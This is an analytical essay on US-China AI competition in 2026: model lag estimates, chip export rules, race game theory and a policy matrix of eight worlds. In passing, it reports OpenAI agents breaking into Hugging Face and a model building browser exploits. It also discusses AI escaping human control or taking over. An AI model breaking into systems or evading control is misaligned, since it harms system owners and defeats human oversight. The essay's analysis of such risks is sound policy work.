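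Scale matters less to an attacker with a few targets. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A country that was months behind and had few chips could still do this.

### How far behind China was in late 2026

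Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so it depends on when it is measured.

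Other estimates cover narrower abilities or different groups of models. Epoch AI's October estimate covers only cybersecurity, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A separate Epoch AI analysis compares Chinese models with American ones, whether or not their weights are public.

| Estimate | Follower and leader | Ability | Lag |
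|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public proprietary models | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and public proprietary models | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | General | 4 months on average |
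| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The cybersecurity lag is longer than Raschka's general one, although AISI found that it had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. The same model can also seem closer to the frontier when measured by its lag in months than by its gap in capability. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind in AISI's tests, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both can be right, because a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when the frontier moves quickly.

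Only the last row compares countries, and its data stop in December 2025. The other rows compare models that anyone can download with closed models. Ergo is open-weight but American, and some Chinese developers keep strong models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. If a closed Chinese model were ahead of Kimi, Raschka's figure would overstate China's lag. The figure also overstates the lag because it uses the date the weights came out. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service twelve days earlier, from 23 October, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days.

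Unreleased models could make the true lag longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, Kimi's weights came out about four months after the frontier first reached that level. Moonshot also had Kimi before the public did, so the true lag is longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the rival does. A leader benefits from keeping its best model private because rivals can neither measure nor distill it.

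Sullivan's estimate of about six months falls within the range of these figures. Whether six months is "easy" depends on what the rival needs to do with the model. Planners could replace the two labels with a more exact question, such as whether, by the end of 2028, a Chinese company will match new frontier models within six months and be able to serve them to as many users. A company could match the models without being able to serve that many users.

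### Chip controls and the November 2026 rule

The United States has expanded its limits on advanced chips for China since October 2022, though not steadily. In January 2026, it reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes. Renting was a larger gap, because the rules restricted the sale of chips to China but did not clearly cover Chinese companies that used the same chips remotely, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on a bill to address this.

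A rule addressing this loophole took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

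The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That limit equals somewhat under 800 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing across several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The stated reason is the risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

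Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. If each new model still arrived two months behind the frontier, Moonshot's lag would grow from two months to eight between six-monthly releases, averaging five, and from two months to fourteen between yearly releases, averaging eight. China's national lag would rise by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

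This is only a prediction from anonymous sources, and it concerns a total loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences and exempts smaller users. A source also said the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. In December 2026 it was too early to see the rule's effect in benchmark scores.

Critics argue that export controls backfire by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, replies that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top national priority, and spent heavily on them, before anyone considered the controls. This shows that the controls did not start the effort, but they could still have sped it up, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. US policymakers therefore have to weigh the time the controls gain now against the chance they will work less well later.

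### Why the cause of easy catch-up matters

Sullivan and Feldman say that in World Three, chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China developed its own source of compute. But controls would still buy time if catching up was easy because of distillation, theft or the spread of algorithms.

Chip controls can slow a rival even when it can copy every method. Suppose the leader needs three months to train a model. A rival with a tenth of the chips would need thirty months for the same run, but copied methods cut the work to a quarter, so it needs seven and a half. If all the rival's chips come from abroad and tighter controls halve the supply, the run takes fifteen months, which is seven and a half months longer.

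Now suppose that the rival makes 90 percent of those chips at home. Halving the foreign share reduces its total supply by only 5 percent, and the run takes 7.9 months instead of 7.5. The controls cost American companies just as much and cause the same friction with allies, but they delay the rival by less than two weeks. Officials in that position would do better to work on getting American systems into use abroad.

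China in late 2026 looks more like the first case. Sullivan's figures of 4 percent for home production and about 40 percent for China's effective share imply that about nine-tenths of its computing power comes from smuggling and remote access, which American rules can at least try to stop. If Chinese factories supplied most of that power, the controls would lose most of their effect, even if China's measured lag stayed the same.

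## Third axis: whether the rival is racing

A country can give up part of its lead to be more cautious if nobody is chasing it. Sullivan and Feldman's third axis is therefore China's strategy. At one end, Beijing is "racing aggressively to the frontier" and pays for huge training runs and competing laboratories. At the other, it concentrates on adoption and diffusion, expects to copy American breakthroughs, and occasionally produces a large model to signal progress. They focus on China because it is America's main competitor at the frontier, and would revise the matrix if another country became one.

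Officials who wrongly believe that China is racing may rush to build dangerous systems to beat it. They may also slow down and lose a lead they needed if they think China isn't racing when it is.

### Racing as conduct

The word "race" has no settled meaning. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition, and its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Several of its papers concern a contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most of them describe as a system that can do valuable work at or above human level, across a broad range of tasks and with some autonomy. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a country could race for AGI and give little thought to what comes after it.

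In the matrix, a country is racing when it commits resources to reaching the frontier first. Four kinds of behaviour would show this. A racing country spends heavily on developing new capabilities as well as on deploying existing ones. Its laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments and ever larger training runs. Its government steers chips, electricity and researchers towards these laboratories. It also becomes more secretive, because it has little reason to share what it learns with rivals.

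Wanting to win is not the same as racing, since a government may want the lead and still decide that it costs too much. Talk is even weaker evidence of racing, because a company that announces it is building AGI may only be trying to attract investors and staff. A country can be close to the frontier because it copies well, or far behind while racing as hard as it can, so estimates of China's lag in months are weak evidence of whether China is racing.

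### Cases that are hard to classify

Private laboratories may race while the state promotes adoption. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier laboratories with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The Chinese laboratories are competing with each other and may push the frontier forward whether or not Beijing asks them to. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that Chinese institutions may act differently from one another, but write that China's overall behaviour will still come close to one pole or the other.

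That leaves open how much state direction a country needs to count as racing. Most people would say the United States is racing, even though its government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. If the same standard applies to China, little state direction is needed, and China is racing if its private companies are trying hard to reach the frontier, even if its ministries care more about factories and hospitals.

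A large model released as a signal is harder to judge, because a rival could launch one whether it is racing or bluffing. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese-language survey, gives the sizes of three recent Chinese models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active, and GLM-5.3 has 743 billion, with 40 billion active. One such model could be a bluff to draw American money into frontier research. Three from competing companies within a few months look more like ordinary business, since each company has to pay for its own. Observers could also check what follows, since a company that is racing must keep paying for experiments and the next model, while one that is bluffing can stop after one impressive launch.

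Most public evidence would not reveal a secret programme. Sullivan and Feldman raise this possibility in World Four, where an America that holds back might find that China had been racing all along. Such a programme would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But a country that builds data centres for everyday AI use could quietly devote some of them to training. Intelligence agencies would have to watch how Chinese companies use their chips as well as how many they have.

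A rival may also want to race but lack the chips. Suppose one laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 8,000 of them to develop its next model, while another has 100,000 and uses 20,000. The smaller laboratory is racing harder, although it will probably lose. It would look like a follower if we counted only the chips used for development. If export controls were loosened, a laboratory that stays behind by choice would use the extra chips to serve more customers, but one held back by scarcity would use them for training. A good test of racing therefore measures both the share of available resources that goes to frontier development and the total.

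### What China was doing in 2026

China is far behind the United States in total AI spending. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said China was pursuing "a different approach to AI". The published version, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of about $162 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual rate.

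The gap shows that China is not matching American investment, but not why. Chan says Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focus on making models efficient, getting people to use them and building AI into the physical world, partly because of constraints on the industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also cites industry constraints, along with Beijing's priorities. If scarcity is the larger cause, China's restraint could end when its chip supply improves.

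The Chinese government is mostly directing AI towards adoption. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want deep and widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, also sees an export strategy based on models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to offer to other countries. Osaji reports that China's 15th Five-Year Plan centralises control over where companies build data centres, and treats this as a step towards cheaper models. The same control would help Beijing concentrate computing power in a few laboratories if it later decided to race.

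People who think China is racing can point to its official plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that this plan comes up in practically every briefing to Congress on the subject. But a country could pursue leadership through adoption as well as by building the most capable model, so the goal is consistent with either racing or not racing.

The main Chinese companies are not as secretive as racers would be. Zhou points out that the developers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all published the full weights, and that these models cost a small fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models. But a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing. It gains users, damages the leader's business and gives away little that the leader does not already know. Openness would be much better evidence against racing if a Chinese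 company took a clear lead and still published its best model. If several companies stopped publishing at once, that would be a warning sign.

The laboratories' stated aims support the racing view. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. By November 2026, some companies were going further. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may want to reach human-level AI without expecting the winner to gain a decisive advantage, and would race less desperately than an American laboratory that expects superintelligence to follow within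 a year.

Some analysts reject the choice between racing and spreading AI widely. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. Research and deployment compete for chips in the short run, but customers' payments also finance research. A company can therefore race while spreading its products, as American companies do.

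On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) warns in the essay that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

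The essay does not say that China will slow down. It describes AI as a strategic technology and blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for damaging trust with repeated rounds of export controls. A follow-up on the journal's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for red lines and human control but also for room for industry to experiment. Earlier, in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?* (2026) argued on the same website that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer to such risks.

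Both texts are rhetoric, and fear of a dangerous technology can lead a government either to hold back or to try to control it first. The essay is more useful as evidence of what Chinese leaders may come to believe about the dangers of a race.

The evidence suggests that China's leading companies are racing about as hard as they can with the chips they have, while the state gives priority to adoption, so China fits neither end of the axis well. A planner who must choose should put China on the racing side, because the companies are doing the training and the state could join them quickly. It would be more useful to ask whether Beijing will move chips, electricity and money from deployment to frontier training by the end of 2028. Officials can watch for that shift, and they would learn more from it than from another impressive model.

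### The argument over the race

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack. Under its three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

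Bauschard (2026) explains in a reply, *The Race to What?*, that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed down more, Amodei argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead, run the safety risks that American companies try to prevent, and use systems such as AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. This argument is strong because it does not depend on knowing China's intentions. If a Chinese lead would be disastrous, even a modest chance of one is a reason to keep developing AI.

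The rule allows little time, though. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Sullivan estimates the American lead at about six months, so giving up all of it would add only that much time. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants to pursue both, by coordinating with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

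Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what the race is for. One country might lead in solving mathematics problems while the other leads in robots, factories or cyber defence. A higher benchmark score becomes a military threat only if it gives one side a usable ability that the other cannot counter. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obediently serve the Chinese state.

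Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead sees a commercial race among a few American companies competing for customers and investors, with Anthropic currently ahead. Karpf does not think such companies should set the pace for everyone. If the race is mainly commercial, proof that China was not racing would do little to slow American laboratories, because they would still be competing with each other. Only a government that could restrain its own companies could use that proof to slow development.

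Others say describing AI as a race leaves out how China thinks about technology. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to its history of internal collapse and aggression by foreign powers, and to the Party's need to keep control of a vast society. A government with those concerns has its own reasons to want AI, and it may value a controllable model more than a slightly more capable one. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* adds that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

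These objections weaken the claim that any Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, but America still needs to keep up in areas where a gap would be dangerous, such as cyber defence. Bauschard and Amodei agree on that, but disagree about how large a lead America should want. Amodei treats a larger lead as a safety margin. Bauschard warns that it could make China think its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that said Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed AGI was near.

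### A choice that responds to the other axes

Technology largely determines whether superintelligence is possible, and American policy can only partly change how hard it is to copy. Racing, however, is a decision that Chinese leaders make after looking at the same evidence as everyone else, and they can reverse it. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that this decision will depend partly on how they judge the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up.

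A government that sees signs that superintelligence is near has more reason to race, because arriving first looks more valuable. But if copying is easy, it also has reason to wait, because a follower can let the Americans pay for the expensive failures. When copying is hard, waiting becomes risky, and a government that expects superintelligence has good reason to start early.

American conduct also affects whether China races, and American officials who plan for a race can help cause one. Export controls make racing more expensive, but they also show Beijing that Washington considers frontier AI decisive. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions and Chinese countermeasures drive each other, until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

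Sullivan and Feldman write that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". Beijing could change its policy that quickly, but building up its capabilities would take much longer, because catching up is hard in World Two and new chip factories take years to build. A late start would leave China far behind just when the leader's AI was improving itself.

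Chinese leaders can foresee this problem, so they would probably not wait for an announcement. Public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, of the kind METR published in November 2026, might be enough to persuade them. If they concluded they had started too late, they might turn to theft, sabotage or military pressure, which work faster than building data centres. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter whether or not they are true. A false rumour of an American breakthrough could set off the same reaction as a real one.

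### A simple race game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| United States | China | Payoffs without shared risk (US, China) | Payoffs with shared risk (US, China) |
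|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2.5, −1.5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

Without shared risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

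The last column adds a danger to everyone, such as losing control of an AI. Each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 points on average. If one country races, the payoffs of 4 and 0 become 2.5 and −1.5. If both race, 2 and 2 become −1 and −1. When China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. But when China races, the United States still does better by racing, since −1 is better than −1.5.

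Shared danger therefore makes mutual restraint stable, but not certain. In this example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one half. At exactly one half, racing and holding back both give an average of 0.75. Inspections and open research help by giving each side more confidence that the other will hold back.

Both sides also have to believe in the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think that each racer lowers both countries' scores by only 0.5 points. They would race whatever America did, and America, expecting this, would race too, even though it feared disaster. If the warning in the *Qiushi* essay reflects what Chinese leaders believe, mutual restraint is easier to reach than if only Americans were worried. If each racer lowered both countries' scores by more than 2 points, and both knew it, each would do better to hold back whatever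 the other did.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds a series of more detailed models for RAND, again with the United States and China as the players. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

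The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. In the table without shared risk, a country that breaks a truce scores 4 instead of 3 in that round. If the other side responds by racing forever, the cheater then scores 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating therefore lowers a country's expected score if the players expect more than one further round. But an AGI breakthrough could end the game. If each round has a better than even chance of being the last, the threat of later punishment is too weak to stop cheating.

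Finally, Root adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from spreading. The simple table suggests why Root is right to be cautious about this. A common danger gives each country a reason to accept a deal, but each still needs to believe that the other will keep it.

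The size of the reward also matters. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a country with enormous AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons, because AI is unlikely to provide a reliable first strike or a perfect defence. If leaders accepted this, the reward for racing while the rival holds back might fall below the reward for mutual restraint, and cheating on a truce would lose its appeal even without a shared catastrophe. Sarah Kreps is optimistic for a different reason. She argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race could make relations more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. The table supports Kreps's case for openness but gives no reason to prefer speed.

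### Setting the pace by agreement

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, treats all three axes as matters for negotiation. In Plan A, the future they prefer, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which AI computing power is at risk.

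Larsen and colleagues recommend the deal but do not expect governments to carry it out. They use the scenario to test whether anyone can tell a detailed and plausible story in which their policy works. Sullivan and Feldman start from the possible worlds instead, so they treat an agreement with China as one policy among many. In World One, they expect such an agreement to be fragile because the two countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify, and either side could gain by breaking it.

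Plan A is meant to address those problems directly. When every laboratory's research is public, governments can see what others are doing, and a country that discovers something first has little time to exploit it. In the race game, openness makes each side more confident that the other is holding back and reduces the reward for racing alone. The plan deliberately makes catching up easy, whereas Amodei wants to preserve the American lead with export controls while negotiating.

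The result would look like World Four on the matrix, with superintelligence, easy catch-up and a China that is not racing. But Sullivan and Feldman imagine America briefly leading alone in World Four, which does not happen in Plan A. The same three answers can describe both a rival that has chosen to wait and one that has signed a treaty, and these call for quite different policies.

Openness also creates a risk, because a secret project could add its own discoveries to everyone else's published research. It would begin at the frontier and need only a little more progress to pull ahead. *AI 2040* has supplements on verification and covert projects because detecting such projects early is so important. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could not recover the lead it had given away, and it would face dozens of capable competitors. Larsen and colleagues accept these risks because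 they do not expect an uncontrolled race to give the winner much of a lead or to leave people in effective control of the AI.

The two governments have taken only small steps in this direction. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. A hotline could help prevent an accident from becoming a conflict, but neither country has yet agreed to let the other check how it trains its models.

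## The eight worlds and the policy each calls for

Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement with China in their eight worlds, along with policies on frontier research, chip exports, secrecy, sales abroad, and protection against accidents and attacks. They judge success by American national security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values.

Private companies build the AI, so the government can steer it only indirectly. Sullivan and Feldman describe many existing policies as an implicit subsidy. Export controls make American companies more valuable by holding back foreign competitors, and investors expect favourable rules when senior officials call AI a national priority. Washington can also fund research, buy AI systems, speed up permits and admit skilled immigrants.

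The essay has drawn few published responses. The Observatorio Global at UDLAP, a Mexican university, published a summary that raises no objections. The most useful criticism comes from people who argue about a single policy, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, without mentioning the matrix.

### World One: a contest for the frontier

In World One, superintelligence is possible, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. Whoever reaches superintelligence first could keep the advantage for a long time, so the most drastic recommendations apply to this world. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), an interview about the essay, Sullivan said many people, including the heads of major American AI laboratories, think we already live in this world. He expects the winner to take "a heck of a lot" in military power, economic growth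 and science, though not quite everything.

The US government might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, close coordination between government and industry, and military-style secrecy. The president might need new powers or could make more use of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives broad authority to regulate industry for national defence. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme in 2024, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

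Such a project might add little money to what companies already spend. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. The government has more to offer in security, electricity and the authority to make companies work together. It would also have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which can try more ideas at once. Sullivan and Feldman leave that choice open. RAND built a separate set of eight scenarios to explore how centralised or decentralised development could help or harm the United States.

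Security has to come before the spending. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run such a programme, says Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If so, an American crash programme would also fund China's research and make copying easy, so a government that mobilised for World One could end up in World Three. Sullivan and Feldman want to protect model weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage, and to tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them. They would restrict every layer of the chip supply chain and coordinate with allies so that China could not buy elsewhere.

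They also want talks with China, because both countries would suffer if people lost control of a superintelligence. These recommendations are in tension. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies have already made an international safety framework harder to reach. Sullivan argues instead that greater technological capacity gives the United States more leverage to secure agreements on risk.

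The United States and China have little record of agreeing on AI so far. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told PBS that this took nearly a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would want the opposite, as Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. That agreement didn't require either country to slow down its AI research. A restraint agreement in World One would require much more, since the leader would be giving up time that it might never get back. Inspectors also have no way to measure AI capability that is comparable to counting warheads. In October 2026, Sullivan said that China was not ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI development, according to The Harvard Crimson.

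Smaller agreements may be possible. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, but warns that a deal limited to what they can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology changes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

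Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself. A country that races may lose, may start a war, or may win and then lose control of what it has built. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides may think they would win. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but that a rival's crash programme could change that. They advise working on safety and not provoking Beijing. This advice suits a government that doubts it is in World One, but is less useful to one with good evidence of a Chinese crash programme.

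If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following. Sullivan and Feldman also want plans for limiting the harm if China gets there first, and for communication and restraint if both countries do.

### World Two: a lead with no close rival

In World Two, superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, but China is not racing. The United States develops it alone, and its main problem is how to use the lead. Research spending stays high enough to reach superintelligence, without a wartime mobilisation. The government still guards model weights, chips and key staff, and stops Chinese buyers from acquiring the intellectual property of failed AI companies.

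Other countries would worry about so much power in one place. Sullivan and Feldman compare winning their trust to the task America faced in 1945, but expect it to be far harder now. They would give allies secure access to the technology and limit its spread elsewhere. At home, the government could work on a new social contract so that most people benefit from productivity gains.

Because no rival is close, they think the United States could slow down on its own until safety work caught up. Whether it could depends on the size of the lead and how fast China could move during a pause. If America stops when it is 24 months ahead, measured at its own pace of progress, the lead lasts 24 months if China advances at that same pace, but only 12 if China moves twice as fast because it knows what works. In the faster case, if American intelligence notices after three months and research resumes at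 once, the lead shrinks by six months.

The fast case is less likely when copying is hard, so the advice is reasonable if Washington watches China closely and can restart quickly. But the pause has to come early, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing once the United States reaches superintelligence. The pause would also need rules that bind all American companies, because they would still be competing with each other.

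Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escapes human control could dominate international relations in place of the state that built it. That risk is the best reason to use the spare time in World Two for safety work.

### World Three: superintelligence that spreads

World Three has superintelligence, easy copying and a China that is racing. Sullivan and Feldman call it a world of all-out proliferation, because rogue states and terrorists could soon have what the leading countries have. Trying to keep the technology from China becomes futile, so the government focuses on resilience by preparing computer networks, biosecurity, infrastructure and the military to withstand attacks that use AI.

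A single national project would bring little security, since others would quickly copy whatever it built. Many private laboratories would fail as superintelligence became a commodity, and the survivors would be those with a better way of earning money, even if their models were no better.

Cooperation with China looks more promising here than in World One. The two countries would work with allies to keep superintelligence away from irresponsible users, and might even agree to restrain their own development. Sullivan and Feldman think the greater danger would make a deal more viable, though still hard to enforce. A country would also give up less by signing, because winning the race would bring only a short-lived advantage.

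Their advice on racing is harder to follow. They say that a lead may be short-lived because rivals copy it, but also that arriving first would matter even more if progress compounded. Both can be true if copying takes a fixed amount of time, because the same delay leaves rivals further behind in capability when progress is faster. But AI may speed up copying too, so arriving first matters more only if progress speeds up by more than copying does.

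Sullivan and Feldman settle on racing defensively, in which the United States keeps up its frontier research and matches each advance with new protection. The value of this policy depends on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders can find and fix weaknesses in power grids and hospitals only once they have an AI capable of exploiting them. The country is then exposed whenever its rival has such an AI and the repairs are unfinished.

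| Copying delay | Repair time | Exposure if the United States is first | Exposure if China is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |

With a copying delay of three months, arriving first cuts exposure by six months, and halving the repair time cuts it by three. With a delay of one month, arriving first cuts exposure by only two months, while halving the repair time still cuts it by three. The easier copying becomes, the more the government should favour resilience over racing. Faster repairs also protect against terrorists and smaller states, whichever great power arrives first.

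Research would also be hard to fund, because investors would be leaving just when the government wanted high spending. By Segal's figures, replacing a quarter of 2024's private investment would cost about $27 billion. That is more than eight times federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, and companies have invested far more since. Racing defensively in World Three would therefore need a large public budget, which Sullivan and Feldman do not discuss.

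### World Four: a lead that lasts months

In World Four, copying is again easy, but China is not racing. The United States could briefly be alone with superintelligence, until others started trying. Sullivan and Feldman find the case for holding back somewhat stronger here than in World Three, because holding back would leave others no breakthrough to copy. The risk is that China is racing in secret or someone else pulls ahead.

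If the United States went on anyway, it could use its lead to block others from reaching the frontier, or it could strengthen its own and its allies' defences and work on safeguards. China would probably turn American breakthroughs into cheap exports and robots, so Washington would need to invest in robotics and manufacturing and spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones took hold.

Blocking others is a poor policy for World Four, where by definition many routes to catching up are open. Better security and stricter export controls could delay some of them, but stopping all of them within months would probably require sabotage or threats of force. A writer for the Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to be well placed to follow an American superintelligence closely, and so doubts there would be a monopoly unless the advantage were immediately decisive.

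IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone. The three expect cyberattacks on AI data centres and perhaps military strikes on computing and energy facilities. On this view, an American plan to use a brief lead against others could provoke China to attack before the United States gained that lead.

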